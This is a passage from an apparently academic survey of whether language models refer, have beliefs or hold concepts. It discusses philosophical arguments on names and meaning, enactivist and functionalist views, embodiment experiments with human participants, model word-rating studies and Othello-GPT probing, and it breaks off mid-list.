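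Steffen Koch has argued that names in a language model's output refer in this way. Samuel Wheeler (not the Wheeler who defended extended functionalism) sets out Koch's argument and rejects it in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* According to Koch, the people who wrote the training texts used "Einstein" to refer to Einstein, and developers build language models to keep using words as those texts do. The chain therefore runs through the model as it does through a person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb.

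Samuel Wheeler objects that training breaks the chain. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books. Kant meant something by his sentences, but that makes no difference to the count, and Wheeler argues that the training texts likewise supply only the probabilities of word sequences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because training on texts about Kant enables a model to answer questions about him, while counting his "ands" doesn't enable anyone to do that. Part of the evidence is also weak, because it consists of ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. Those answers come from published descriptions and not from introspection, as is stated in one of them.

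Kripke's own account causes more trouble for Koch, because it requires whoever picks up a name to intend to use it for the same bearer as before. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has not continued the chain. If models need this intention, an appeal to chains of use cannot help to show that they have intentions, because it already assumes that they have this one.

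Samuel Wheeler appeals to the intentions of designers instead of to chains. He and his son, also called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and both get automatic messages from the same bank. When a message is addressed to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. It refers to him because he once filled in a form and the bank set up its system to use what he wrote. Similarly, the designers of a language model built it to produce true and relevant sentences, and when it works as they intended, its sentences are true or false.

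This explanation fits the office agent well. When the agent writes that Baker's invoice is due on Friday, "Baker" refers to the supplier a clerk entered under that name. But the explanation doesn't require the agent to have beliefs. Another of Samuel Wheeler's examples is a thermostat that displays the temperature as 70.3 degrees. He thinks the display is true but the thermostat has no intentions.

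### A name nobody had used before

A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare also refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much such copying can explain. A program that picks words at random from a library copies meaningful words, but if it happened to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean no more than letters the wind has drawn in sand. But a program that keeps a sentence's structure and swaps the name might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

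Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models also preserve the "intelligibility" of their training texts. A model trained on text that people could understand produces more of it, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. New sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from the training texts, even if the model means nothing by them.

New names don't fit this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and list some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder case, in which a model makes a picture out of typed characters, names its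 parts, which did not exist until the model drew them, and then describes the picture using those names.

A human intention might still be responsible for what the new names refer to. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look for one and find a difficulty with each:

- During fine-tuning, people rate a model's answers and so steer it towards human goals. But models that have never had this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
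- The designers may have intended the model's words to be meaningful. But suppose that one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another team builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's text meant anything.
- The user may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the same prompt could come by chance from a program that strings random words together.
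- Readers may supply the meaning. But imagine frogs that evolved to croak something like "rain" only before wet nights. Listeners could learn about the weather from the frogs, who would still not be speaking English.

The second difficulty applies to Samuel Wheeler's proposal, but he could reply that purposes often make this kind of difference. A bit of scrap metal that happens to fit a lock isn't a key, though a locksmith could make a key exactly like it. That seems a reasonable answer for a thermostat or a bank's e-mails, where the designers decided what each output would stand for, but it is less convincing for Marion Starlight, whom no designer had in mind.

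The difficulty disappears if the model itself intended to use the name for Robespierre. Interpretationists can say that it did, provided that beliefs, desires and intentions explain its behaviour well, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence for such states. The evidence seems modest, and Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer at all. "Marion Starlight" might instead just abbreviate "the person who did all these things". The words of that description did occur in the training data, and they would provide the reference. But somebody normally has to introduce a name as an abbreviation, and it is hard to say what that would involve without an intention.

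### Whether meaning requires an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, tie meaning even more closely to intention and draw the opposite conclusion:

1. A language model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

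Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and supposes that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that she has not said something true. If so, the meaning of "bat" here depends on what she intended, even though the whole situation favours the other meaning. They then extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada, and the speaker's intention has to determine which conventions apply.

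A common reply is that plenty of meaningful speech lacks complicated intentions. The philosopher Paul Grice had analysed meaning something as intending to affect an audience by getting them to recognize that intention. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, notes that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has no such intention. This is a good objection to treating Grice's analysis as a condition on all language, but it doesn't apply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who require much less. On their view, Sita has the necessary intention if her thought about an animal leads her to say "bat". The two-year-old's thought about a cookie presumably leads to "want" in the same way.

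A better reply is that Sita's case shows only that an intention can override the context. The context may still settle what a word means when there is no such intention. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the meaning that will teach them something, which gives the word what they call an "ersatz meaning". But the question was about mammals, which seems to be a reason why the word *does* mean the animal. Even where both meanings remain open, the word isn't meaningless, because it can refer only to one of those two things.

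Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also denies that words need a speaker with beliefs to be meaningful. He argues that language models, at least those that have only learned to predict missing words, lack the kind of function that would give them mental states with content, but that they can use words meaningfully because the language already exists. On a theory of names he takes from Gareth Evans, a model can use a name that people keep in circulation but cannot help establish the practice of using it. This plausibly explains how "Einstein" works in a model's output, but it leaves "Marion Starlight" without a reference.

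The second premise depends partly on how language models process words. A model represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could distinguish the two. Grindrod explains that older systems did keep one vector for each word throughout, but current models do so only at the first step. They then replace each vector with a weighted sum of the vectors around it, giving more weight to more relevant words.

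A toy example with two numbers in each vector, the first for animals and the second for sport, shows the effect. Let "bat" start at (0.5, 0.5), with "cave" at (1, 0) and "innings" at (0, 1). If the model gives a weight of 0.6 to "bat" itself and 0.4 to its neighbour, then

- next to "cave", the new vector is 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3);
- next to "innings", it is 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7).

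Real models use thousands of numbers and repeat the process many times, so the two uses of "bat" can end up with very different vectors.

This answers the argument about ambiguity, but a model's vectors can differ between two uses of "bat" without being about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that if a community wrote in a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, a model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This assumes that the texts would have the same statistics. But people write about what they see and do, so a community that used "rain" to mean bread would hardly use the word in the same sentences as we do. If the meanings differed only in ways that no text could reveal, the case would resemble Twin Earth, and nobody concludes from Twin Earth that Ava's word "water" is meaningless.

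Even a sound version of this argument could not show that machines lack intentions, because it uses that claim as a premise. Its failure would not show that machines have intentions either, since something can have meaning without having beliefs, as a photocopied page does. The debate about reference may therefore establish that the office agent's messages are about invoice 41 without settling whether the agent has any beliefs about the invoice.

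### Minds before content

Enactivists who write about language focus more on what people do to belong to a community than on what words inherit from one. Hutto and Myin deny that basic minds have content in a strict sense. Hutto and colleagues explain that a state has such content only if it represents the world as being a certain way and is correct when the world is that way. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they don't represent the tree as being a hundred years old, and they aren't incorrect if a drought has made them misleading. Hutto and Myin argue that no amount of such correlation creates a condition of correctness. An animal can still be directed towards food without representing it as being any particular way, because its ancestors survived by responding to food.

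On their view, correctness comes from people correcting one another. A small child says "doggy" when she sees a cat, and her father says that it's a cat. He treats the sound she made as a mistaken claim, and in time she comes to treat her own words and other people's as claims that can be right or wrong. She can then think that something is true as well as respond to what is in front of her.

Critics have asked how a child could enter such a practice without already having contentful thoughts, since she seems to need to notice that adults use "dog" for dogs. Hutto and Myin answer that she can start with imitation, shared attention and a readiness to go along with others, none of which requires content. Learning may well start this way, but it is less clear that the first correction creates the content instead of improving a thought the child already had.

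On Hutto and Myin's theory, a robot that finds its way to a socket would have no contentful beliefs, however skilful it became. The theory does predict content in thoughts about debts, which looked like the hardest case for enactivism. If a machine could become a full member of the practice of lending, it could presumably have thoughts about loans, unless membership requires a living creature with a basic mind. In Hutto and Myin's account, content develops from the activity of organisms, whereas a language model starts with finished texts.

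### Making sense together

Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo coined the term "participatory sense-making" in 2007 for cases in which people's sense-making changes through their interaction. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor sometimes both step to one side, then both to the other, and so on. The interaction continues for a moment even though each wants to get past. De Jaegher and Di Paolo count an encounter as a social interaction only if it sustains itself to some extent in this way while the people in it remain autonomous. If one person pushes the other aside, the encounter is no longer a social interaction by this criterion.

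An experiment that Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published in 2009 illustrates what interaction can add. Two people who could not see each other moved cursors along an invisible line. Each felt a touch on the finger when their cursor met the other person's cursor, a "shadow" that copied that cursor's movements at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. About two-thirds of the clicks were correct, and under a quarter were responses to the shadow. Yet each touch of the cursor was no more likely to lead to a click than each touch of the shadow. People touched the cursor more often because both of them felt the contact and turned back, which kept them together, whereas someone whose shadow was touched felt nothing and moved on.

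The participants solved the problem together even though neither could tell the cursor from the shadow by touch. Studying one participant alone would not reveal how they did it. The result does not seem to depend on the participants being alive, because Di Paolo and two colleagues soon reproduced the main pattern with simulated agents, which had no metabolism and nothing at stake. Enactivists can reply that the agents coordinated their movements without making sense of anything, but then the experiment supports only the enactivist account of coordination.

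Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and De Jaegher extended the theory to language in their 2018 book *Linguistic Bodies*. They begin with acts that one person cannot complete alone. When Ava's colleague holds out fifty pounds, for example, he has not lent her anything until she takes it as a loan. If she thinks it is a present, they have to sort out what has happened. Communities settle on recognizable ways of making such acts work, and eventually people can make a promise or call in a loan with a few words. A speaker adopts other people's phrases and points of view, finds that they conflict, and has to keep working out what to say in her own voice. Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher call someone who lives this way a linguistic body, which they consider as unfinished and precarious as an organic one.

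On this account, producing sentences is a small part of language. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann conclude that language models fall outside language in this theory's sense. The theory's account of how people become speakers is attractive, and it explains why "I owe you fifty pounds" is more than a description. But it does not show that every speaker must become one in the same way.

In *Semi-Participants*, Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov give such models an intermediate status. A semi-participant works with the traces a shared practice has left in language but stays outside the practice, whose norms full participants help to create, negotiate and repair. For example, a model can produce correct instructions for boiling water without ever having felt the weight of a pot or learned from a parent not to touch it. The authors accept that some recent models evaluate and revise their own outputs,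 but object that people chose the standard of evaluation. They reserve "reflexivity" for the ability to revise that standard.

Most people never revise the standards for debts, though. Ava learned them, follows them and would be puzzled if someone asked her to renegotiate them. If having the concept of a debt required her to change what counts as one, she might not have it. Perhaps she only needs to be able to object to an unfair rule. That condition is more reasonable, and a language model's text can also appear to meet it.

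### Machines that do not care

In 1979, John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing programs that answered questions about stories. To follow a story in which someone is humiliated, a reader draws on a sense of what it is to risk losing other people's respect, and Haugeland doubted that a machine could understand such a story if nothing mattered to it.

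His later essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) turned this into a theory of what it takes to have thoughts about objects. Suppose a chess player sees her opponent's rook on a square it could not have reached. If she is committed to the game, she checks whether she saw correctly and whether somebody knocked the board, and if neither explanation works, she protests or stops playing. Haugeland held that rooks exist for her as rooks only because she insists that they behave according to the rules. Similarly, a scientist is thinking about real objects only if she refuses to tolerate results that her theory rules out, and is prepared in the end to abandon the theory.

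He called this an existential commitment, because the person has to be willing to stand by a way of life or give it up. He accepted that animals lack this commitment and that their states are not fully intentional. This is a serious problem for his account, because most people are more confident that a dog believes its dinner is in the bowl than they are of any theory of commitment. His account therefore seems better suited to explaining claims to objective truth than belief in general.

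Debts are more like chess than like dinner because they depend on shared rules. Suppose the office agent's records show invoice 41 as paid, but the supplier reports that no money has arrived. The agent compares the bank statement with the ledger, finds a wrong digit in the account number, and will not close the month's accounts until the totals agree. It behaves as if it insisted on the rules. Haugeland would answer that someone instructed it to reconcile the accounts, and that it would let the error stand just as readily if the instruction changed. Some human bookkeepers would do the same, but a human bookkeeper, unlike the agent, could care about being honest or keeping her job, and perhaps does. Haugeland did not think this required a metabolism, but he concluded, as the enactivists did, that nothing is at stake for the machine.

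### Learning to be predictable

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people use talk of beliefs and intentions to regulate themselves and one another, and that they become easier to understand as a result. When Ava tells her colleague, "I'll pay you on Friday," she gives him a prediction and also commits herself to making it true. If she hasn't paid by Saturday, he will remind her of what she said rather than conclude that his theory of her mind was mistaken. Parents talk to children this way long before the description is accurate, for instance by telling a three-year-old that of course he meant to give the toy back.

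Tadeusz Zawidzki developed a similar idea in *Mindshaping* (2013). He argued that people coordinate so well because they make their minds alike by imitating, teaching and punishing oddity, and that reading other minds accurately depends on this shaping. This idea helps interpretationism explain why Dennett's observer can predict Ava by assuming that she is rational and keeps her word. On McGeer's and Zawidzki's view, the assumption works because other people have spent years training her to fit it.

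Fine-tuning looks like a crude version of the same process, since it trains a model to admit errors, express doubt and keep its commitments. The resulting persona is more coherent and easier to interpret than the model was before. If being shaped to fit a pattern of beliefs and intentions is part of having them, this supports the view that the machine has them. But the shaping is mostly one-way and stops when training ends, whereas Ava also shapes her colleague, and both of them go on changing. Another difference is that a child resists being shaped.

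### Holding an agent to its word

The office agent can do much of what people do when they owe money. Suppose it writes to Baker, the supplier, on Tuesday and promises to pay on Friday, but on Friday it pays the wrong account. When Baker complains, the agent replies with an apology, finds the error and sends the money again. Is it taking part in the practice of owing and paying, or only producing the sentences that go with it?

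Leighton distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible for meeting them. A norm-sensitive system tracks norms and adjusts when it breaks them. To be norm-responsible, a system must recognize the norms as binding on itself and treat its statements as its own commitments. Leighton holds that language models are norm-sensitive participants in language but entirely lack norm-responsibility. For example, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia apologizes and gives Canberra when a user corrects it, but it may give Sydney again in a new conversation.

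That evidence is weaker for an agent with stored notes. If the correct account number goes into the supplier's record, the agent will use it next month. Leighton replies that retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as owning it, since the system feels no pressure to reconcile that statement with what it produces now. But Otto would also repeat a mistake if he hadn't written the correction in his notebook, and nobody would conclude that he had no commitments. Engineers can also make an agent check a new promise against old ones and refuse to continue until they are consistent. Leighton presents the gap both as a limit of current systems and as a difference in kind that better training will not remove, but the examples of forgotten corrections support only the first claim.

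Keeping a promise provides a more useful test than apologizing for breaking one. In a badly designed system, the part that writes letters has no connection with the part that schedules payments, so the agent can write "We will pay on Friday" without scheduling a payment. Such a system reproduces only the language of the practice. In a better system, making the promise schedules the payment and leads to a warning to Baker if the bank is closed. The promise then has the same role in the agent's behaviour as Ava's promise has in hers. Anyone can check this difference by looking at what the system does, and a functionalist who already credits the agent with intending to pay can also credit the better system with intending to keep its word.

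Sanctions are harder to transfer. If Ava never repays her colleague, he stops trusting her, and she loses a friend as well as the chance of another loan. If the agent pays late, Baker charges a fee, and the office pays that too. The manager may lower the agent's spending limit, which will change what it does, but a loose cable would also change what it does without being a sanction. A functionalist can say the lower limit is a sanction if the agent acts to avoid it and behaves differently afterwards because of it. An enactivist, or Haugeland, will say the agent can't be punished because it has nothing to lose.

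As Leighton says, responsibility for what a model produces falls on its developers, the organizations that deploy it and its users. But being responsible for a debt is different from intending to pay it. A human bookkeeper who pays Baker's invoice owes Baker nothing herself, and if the office fails to pay, Baker will sue the office. She still believes that the office owes the money and intends to send it on Friday. Nobody had claimed that the agent is a debtor, and the fact that it cannot be sued is no reason to deny that it has the bookkeeper's belief. A 4E theorist who denies this has to argue that the bookkeeper can have the belief only because she could have been a debtor herself, or because she has dealt all her life with people who cared whether she kept her word.

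## Experiments on whether concepts depend on the body, 2002 to 2025

It is easier to test whether concepts depend on the body than to test how a person is shaped by others expecting her to keep her word. Nobody can raise a person without that expectation for an experiment, but bodies already differ. Some people are born without arms, others have never seen anything, and language models have no limbs or sense organs. If Lakoff and Johnson were right that people build even abstract concepts out of bodily experience, these differences should affect what a person or a model can understand.

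How much a person's body should affect their concepts depends on the kind of dependence claimed. People might need bodily experience to acquire a concept, or they might need their bodily systems to use it normally. A stronger claim, about constitution, is that bodily processes are part of the concept. This claim is much harder to test.

### Handing over a pen

Glenberg and Kaschak (2002), in *Grounding language in action*, reported what became the best-known evidence that people understand sentences partly with the systems that move their limbs. Participants decided whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the participant, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". To answer yes, participants released a middle key and pressed another that was either nearer to their body or further away. They responded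 faster when the movement in the sentence was in the same direction as their own. In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9 per cent of the average response time.

Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that someone who understands the sentence about Art simulates receiving a pen, which prepares her arm to move towards her body. They found a similar effect for sentences in which nothing physical changed hands, such as one person telling another a story. If they were right, even understanding that Ava has repaid her colleague by bank transfer might involve the arm.

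Other psychologists had trouble repeating the result, so 18 laboratories tested it together. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) describes the project, which Glenberg also joined. The researchers registered their methods and criteria in advance. They would count an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible and one above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier studies. Participants heard the sentences through headphones, and the colour of a square on the screen told them which key to press for yes. After exclusions, 1,278 participants remained. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, that the 903 native speakers of English took to lift a finger from the first key.

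| Sentence | Answer key nearer the body | Answer key further away |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| "You handed Art the pen" | 1,941 | 1,942 |

When the directions matched, the average time was (1,928 + 1,942) / 2 = 1,935 milliseconds. When they didn't match, it was (1,929 + 1,941) / 2 = 1,935 milliseconds. The effect had disappeared, and none of the 18 laboratories found a reliable one.

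The failed replication removes a standard piece of evidence, but it doesn't refute the view that the motor system helps people to understand language. Morey and colleagues used one version of the task, from 2006, and they point out that brain scans also show motor activity while people process language. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have argued, however, that this kind of activity could result from understanding an action word. When Ava reads the word "lemon", her mouth may water because she understands the word, but the saliva isn't part of its meaning. Even a successful replication wouldn't have ruled out Mahon and Caramazza's explanation. It also remains possible that motor activity is part of understanding "handed" but doesn't make anyone's arm move sooner.

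### Understanding hands without having them

In 2016, Caramazza and Gilles Vannuscorps published a more direct test in eight experiments with a small group of people born with severely shortened arms or no arms. If people understand others' actions by silently imitating them in their own motor system, then people who have never had hands should find other people's hand movements harder to follow. The experiments tested how well participants perceived, understood and remembered such movements, and how well they predicted the outcomes. The participants did about as well as people with typical arms, although results varied somewhat between individuals.

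People tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it is, except where the next position would be awkward for a real arm. Psychologists had taken this bias as a sign that observers simulate the movement, but people with no arms to simulate it with also showed the bias.

A smaller study had suggested the opposite. In 2005 Marion Funk, Maggie Shiffrar and Peter Brugger tested two people born without hands. The one who had phantom sensations of hands saw ambiguous hand movements much as other people do, while the one without them did not. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason to consider what a person's brain represents as well as which limbs they have.

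A defender of simulation can also say that people without arms often do with their feet what others do with their hands, so they may simulate grasping with a foot. This is plausible for picking up a bottle, but less so for the bias about awkward positions, because a leg doesn't bend in the same places as an arm.

The 2016 experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that nobody needs hands to acquire the concept of grasping or to use it normally. They are weaker evidence about what the concept consists of. Perhaps a motor programme for the hand is part of the concept in most people, and something else plays the same role in people without hands. This would fit functionalism well, as one concept with two realizations. The experiments also don't show that a machine with no body could have the concept, since everyone in them had a living body and had spent years among people with hands.

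### Colour without sight

In 1690 John Locke wrote about a blind man who, after much study, said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke used the story to argue that nobody can get the idea of a colour from words. Later work on people blind from birth suggests that Locke was partly right, but that these people understand far more about colour and vision than his story implies.

In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child called Kelli. When asked to look up, sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back, while Kelli kept her head still and raised her hands. She used "look" to mean exploring something with her hands, as distinct from merely touching it. She also understood that other people, unlike her, could see things at a distance.

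Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared what 20 adults blind from birth and a group of sighted adults knew about how animals look. The participants ranked animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed fairly well on everything except colour. The blind participants seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal, for example, can infer that it has fur without being told. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others tell them, we would expect the groups to agree on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to describe.

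In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way, so the blind adults knew much more than a list of memorized facts. Both groups expected two bananas to share a colour because bananas are a natural kind, and two stop signs to share one because the colour has a purpose, but did not expect two cars to.

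Andrew Connolly, Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill had found a subtler difference in 2007. They gave blind and sighted people the names of three fruits or vegetables at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Colour influenced sighted people's choices but not blind people's, even when the blind participants knew the colours well. The two groups chose alike for household objects, whose colours vary.

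So a blind person can believe that strawberries are red, reason from that belief and explain it, although colour plays a smaller part in how she groups fruit than in how a sighted person does. The two can plausibly share the belief on the content reading of the question about machines, but they don't on the full reading, because the sighted person's belief includes a readiness to picture the colour. Most people would not conclude that she has no concept of red. Anyone who denies a machine the concept only because it has never seen red would have to deny it to her too.

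Blind people still have touch, hearing and their other senses, and touch provides some of the same information as sight, such as shape. A language model trained only on text has no senses, but it also lacks much else that people have.

### Word ratings from people and models

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the thing is. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

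The researchers gave four language models nearly the same instructions as the human raters, changing only one phrase. When they asked to what extent the model experienced a thing by smelling it or moving a foot, the reply was that it had no biological body, so they asked instead to what extent "human beings" experience it. The reworded task tested what the models could report about human experience, and a person can also know such things about experiences she has never had.

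GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand or arm. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings put the words in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. But the correlation was only 0.64 for excitement, which the study does not count as a sensory or motor feature. People disagree about how exciting things are, so even a perfect model of one person would not match another very well. A fairer test compares how closely a model agrees with individual people to how closely they agree with one another. The table gives the number of these comparisons in which Xu and colleagues found no evidence that the model did worse.

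| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, excitement, size and others | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| The six senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Actions with five parts of the body | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The study's title fits GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini better than it fits GPT-4, the only model that had any successes in the two lower rows. For touch, vision and the hand, GPT-4's answers matched people's answers slightly better than people's answers matched one another. This may be partly a statistical effect, because a model that always gives roughly the average answer tends to match each person better than another person with idiosyncratic answers does.

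Xu and colleagues also compared whole profiles. On this measure, pasta should be closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both have a smell. The two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the features in the first row, but much less well on bodily action. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how they move, or that concepts of movement depend more on having moved. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

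In *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, Hollander (2025) gave models the original Lancaster instructions and also concluded that the models struggle with embodied knowledge. This is a one-paragraph conference abstract that reports no correlations, so it adds little evidence.

### Pictures, larger models and further training

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5. Its ratings improved most over GPT-3.5's for features closely connected with vision, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. The figure was 26 per cent when Google's text-only PaLM was compared with its image-trained Gemini. Xu and colleagues infer that training on images helps, although they acknowledge that the companies disclose too little about training to isolate the cause. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later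 model trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4, which makes the inference less secure.

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, even though the model can process images. This is another reason for caution, because learning from pictures evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's ratings of visual experience will match people's.

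*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) is the largest newer comparison. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which rated 751 nouns on 14 features, among them colour, taste, movement, emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people, and larger models generally did better. The paper reports that sensory ratings remained far below the human level in two small models from Google's Gemma family, so the 2025 finding still holds for small models. The overall gap is now modest for the largest models, but an average over 14 features doesn't establish whether they still do worst on the sensory ones.

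Wu and colleagues also showed that the gap can shrink easily. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's match with people on bodily action also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on questions and answers about the same subject helped much less.

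The model learned to produce better numbers without gaining eyes or hands, perhaps by drawing on information it had already picked up from text. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance on a test from the competence it is meant to measure, and they warn that a model's original training data may have included the test material. The Lancaster ratings are public, so they could have been in this model's data. Tests with new words and new kinds of question would measure a model's competence better.

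Even a perfect score would not settle the main dispute. A model could rate "thirst" exactly as Ava does, as something people feel inside their bodies and relieve with their mouths, and never want a drink, because the rating is evidence only of knowledge about thirst. Nor would a low score settle whether a model can intend to repay a loan, as Ava does, because someone can be poor at estimating how much people use their hands to deal with money and still have that intention.

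### What comes to mind first

Chlapanis and colleagues also tried a task that, unlike ratings, didn't specify which features to consider. They asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations between words. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions or inner states.

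The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

The size of this gap is a little misleading. The human figures compare averages over groups of people, and one person listing four properties would presumably match a group much less closely than another group does. Ten runs of one model are more like asking one person ten times. Also, the people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. These points don't explain why the models leave out feelings in particular, so some of the difference is probably real.

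The philosopher Dove argues that human knowledge of meanings depends partly on sensory and motor systems and partly on language, and that language models show how much language alone can provide. The results mostly fit this view. When asked, the models can predict how strongly people connect a word with emotion, but their output mentions emotion less often when the prompt doesn't ask about it.

Debt is an abstract concept of this kind. If asked what the word brings to mind, Ava might mention a sleepless night or her colleague's face, while the office agent would list a loan, interest and a creditor. But what comes to mind first is only part of having a concept, since Ava still believes that she owes fifty pounds in a week when the debt doesn't keep her awake.

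## Language models judged by functionalist criteria, 2022 to 2026

A functionalist cares more about what the office agent's states do than about what the word "debt" brings to mind. If one of those states changes when invoice 41 arrives, combines with the agent's goals and leads to a payment, we have good reason to call it a belief that the invoice is unpaid. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such states by examining and altering the inner workings of language models, and by testing whether a model's answers fit together as a believer's would.

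### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a grid of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she turns the trapped discs over to her colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written out as lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3". Its vocabulary consisted of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can move. The model was trained only to predict the next move, with no information about the board, the colours of the discs or the rules. Training reduced the rate at which its top prediction was illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

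Memorisation alone doesn't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained on games that began with just three of them still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues used a probe to test whether the model kept track of the board. The probe was a separate small network that received only the model's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes a text. The probe used these numbers to classify each square as empty, black or white. Its error rate was 1.7 per cent at best, compared with about 26 per cent for a similar probe applied to a network with random weights.

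A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to reconstruct the board by itself. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, for example from white to black. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one.

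Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of these states. The model sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, not by whether they are black or white. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" one move later. With these categories, a probe that did little more than multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up was right about more than 99 per cent of squares. The researchers could then change a disc's owner by simple addition:

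x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations, p is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", and α sets the size of the change. If the altered board allowed eight moves, for example, the errors were the illegal moves among the model's eight most likely moves, plus the legal moves missing from them. The model made 2.72 such errors on average without the change to the activations and 0.10 with it.

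*Emergent World Representations* describes one small network, but its finding seems to be general. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven model families, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that all of them could identify board positions with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use Othello-GPT to judge language models by five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representations:

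- A representation carries information about what it represents.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
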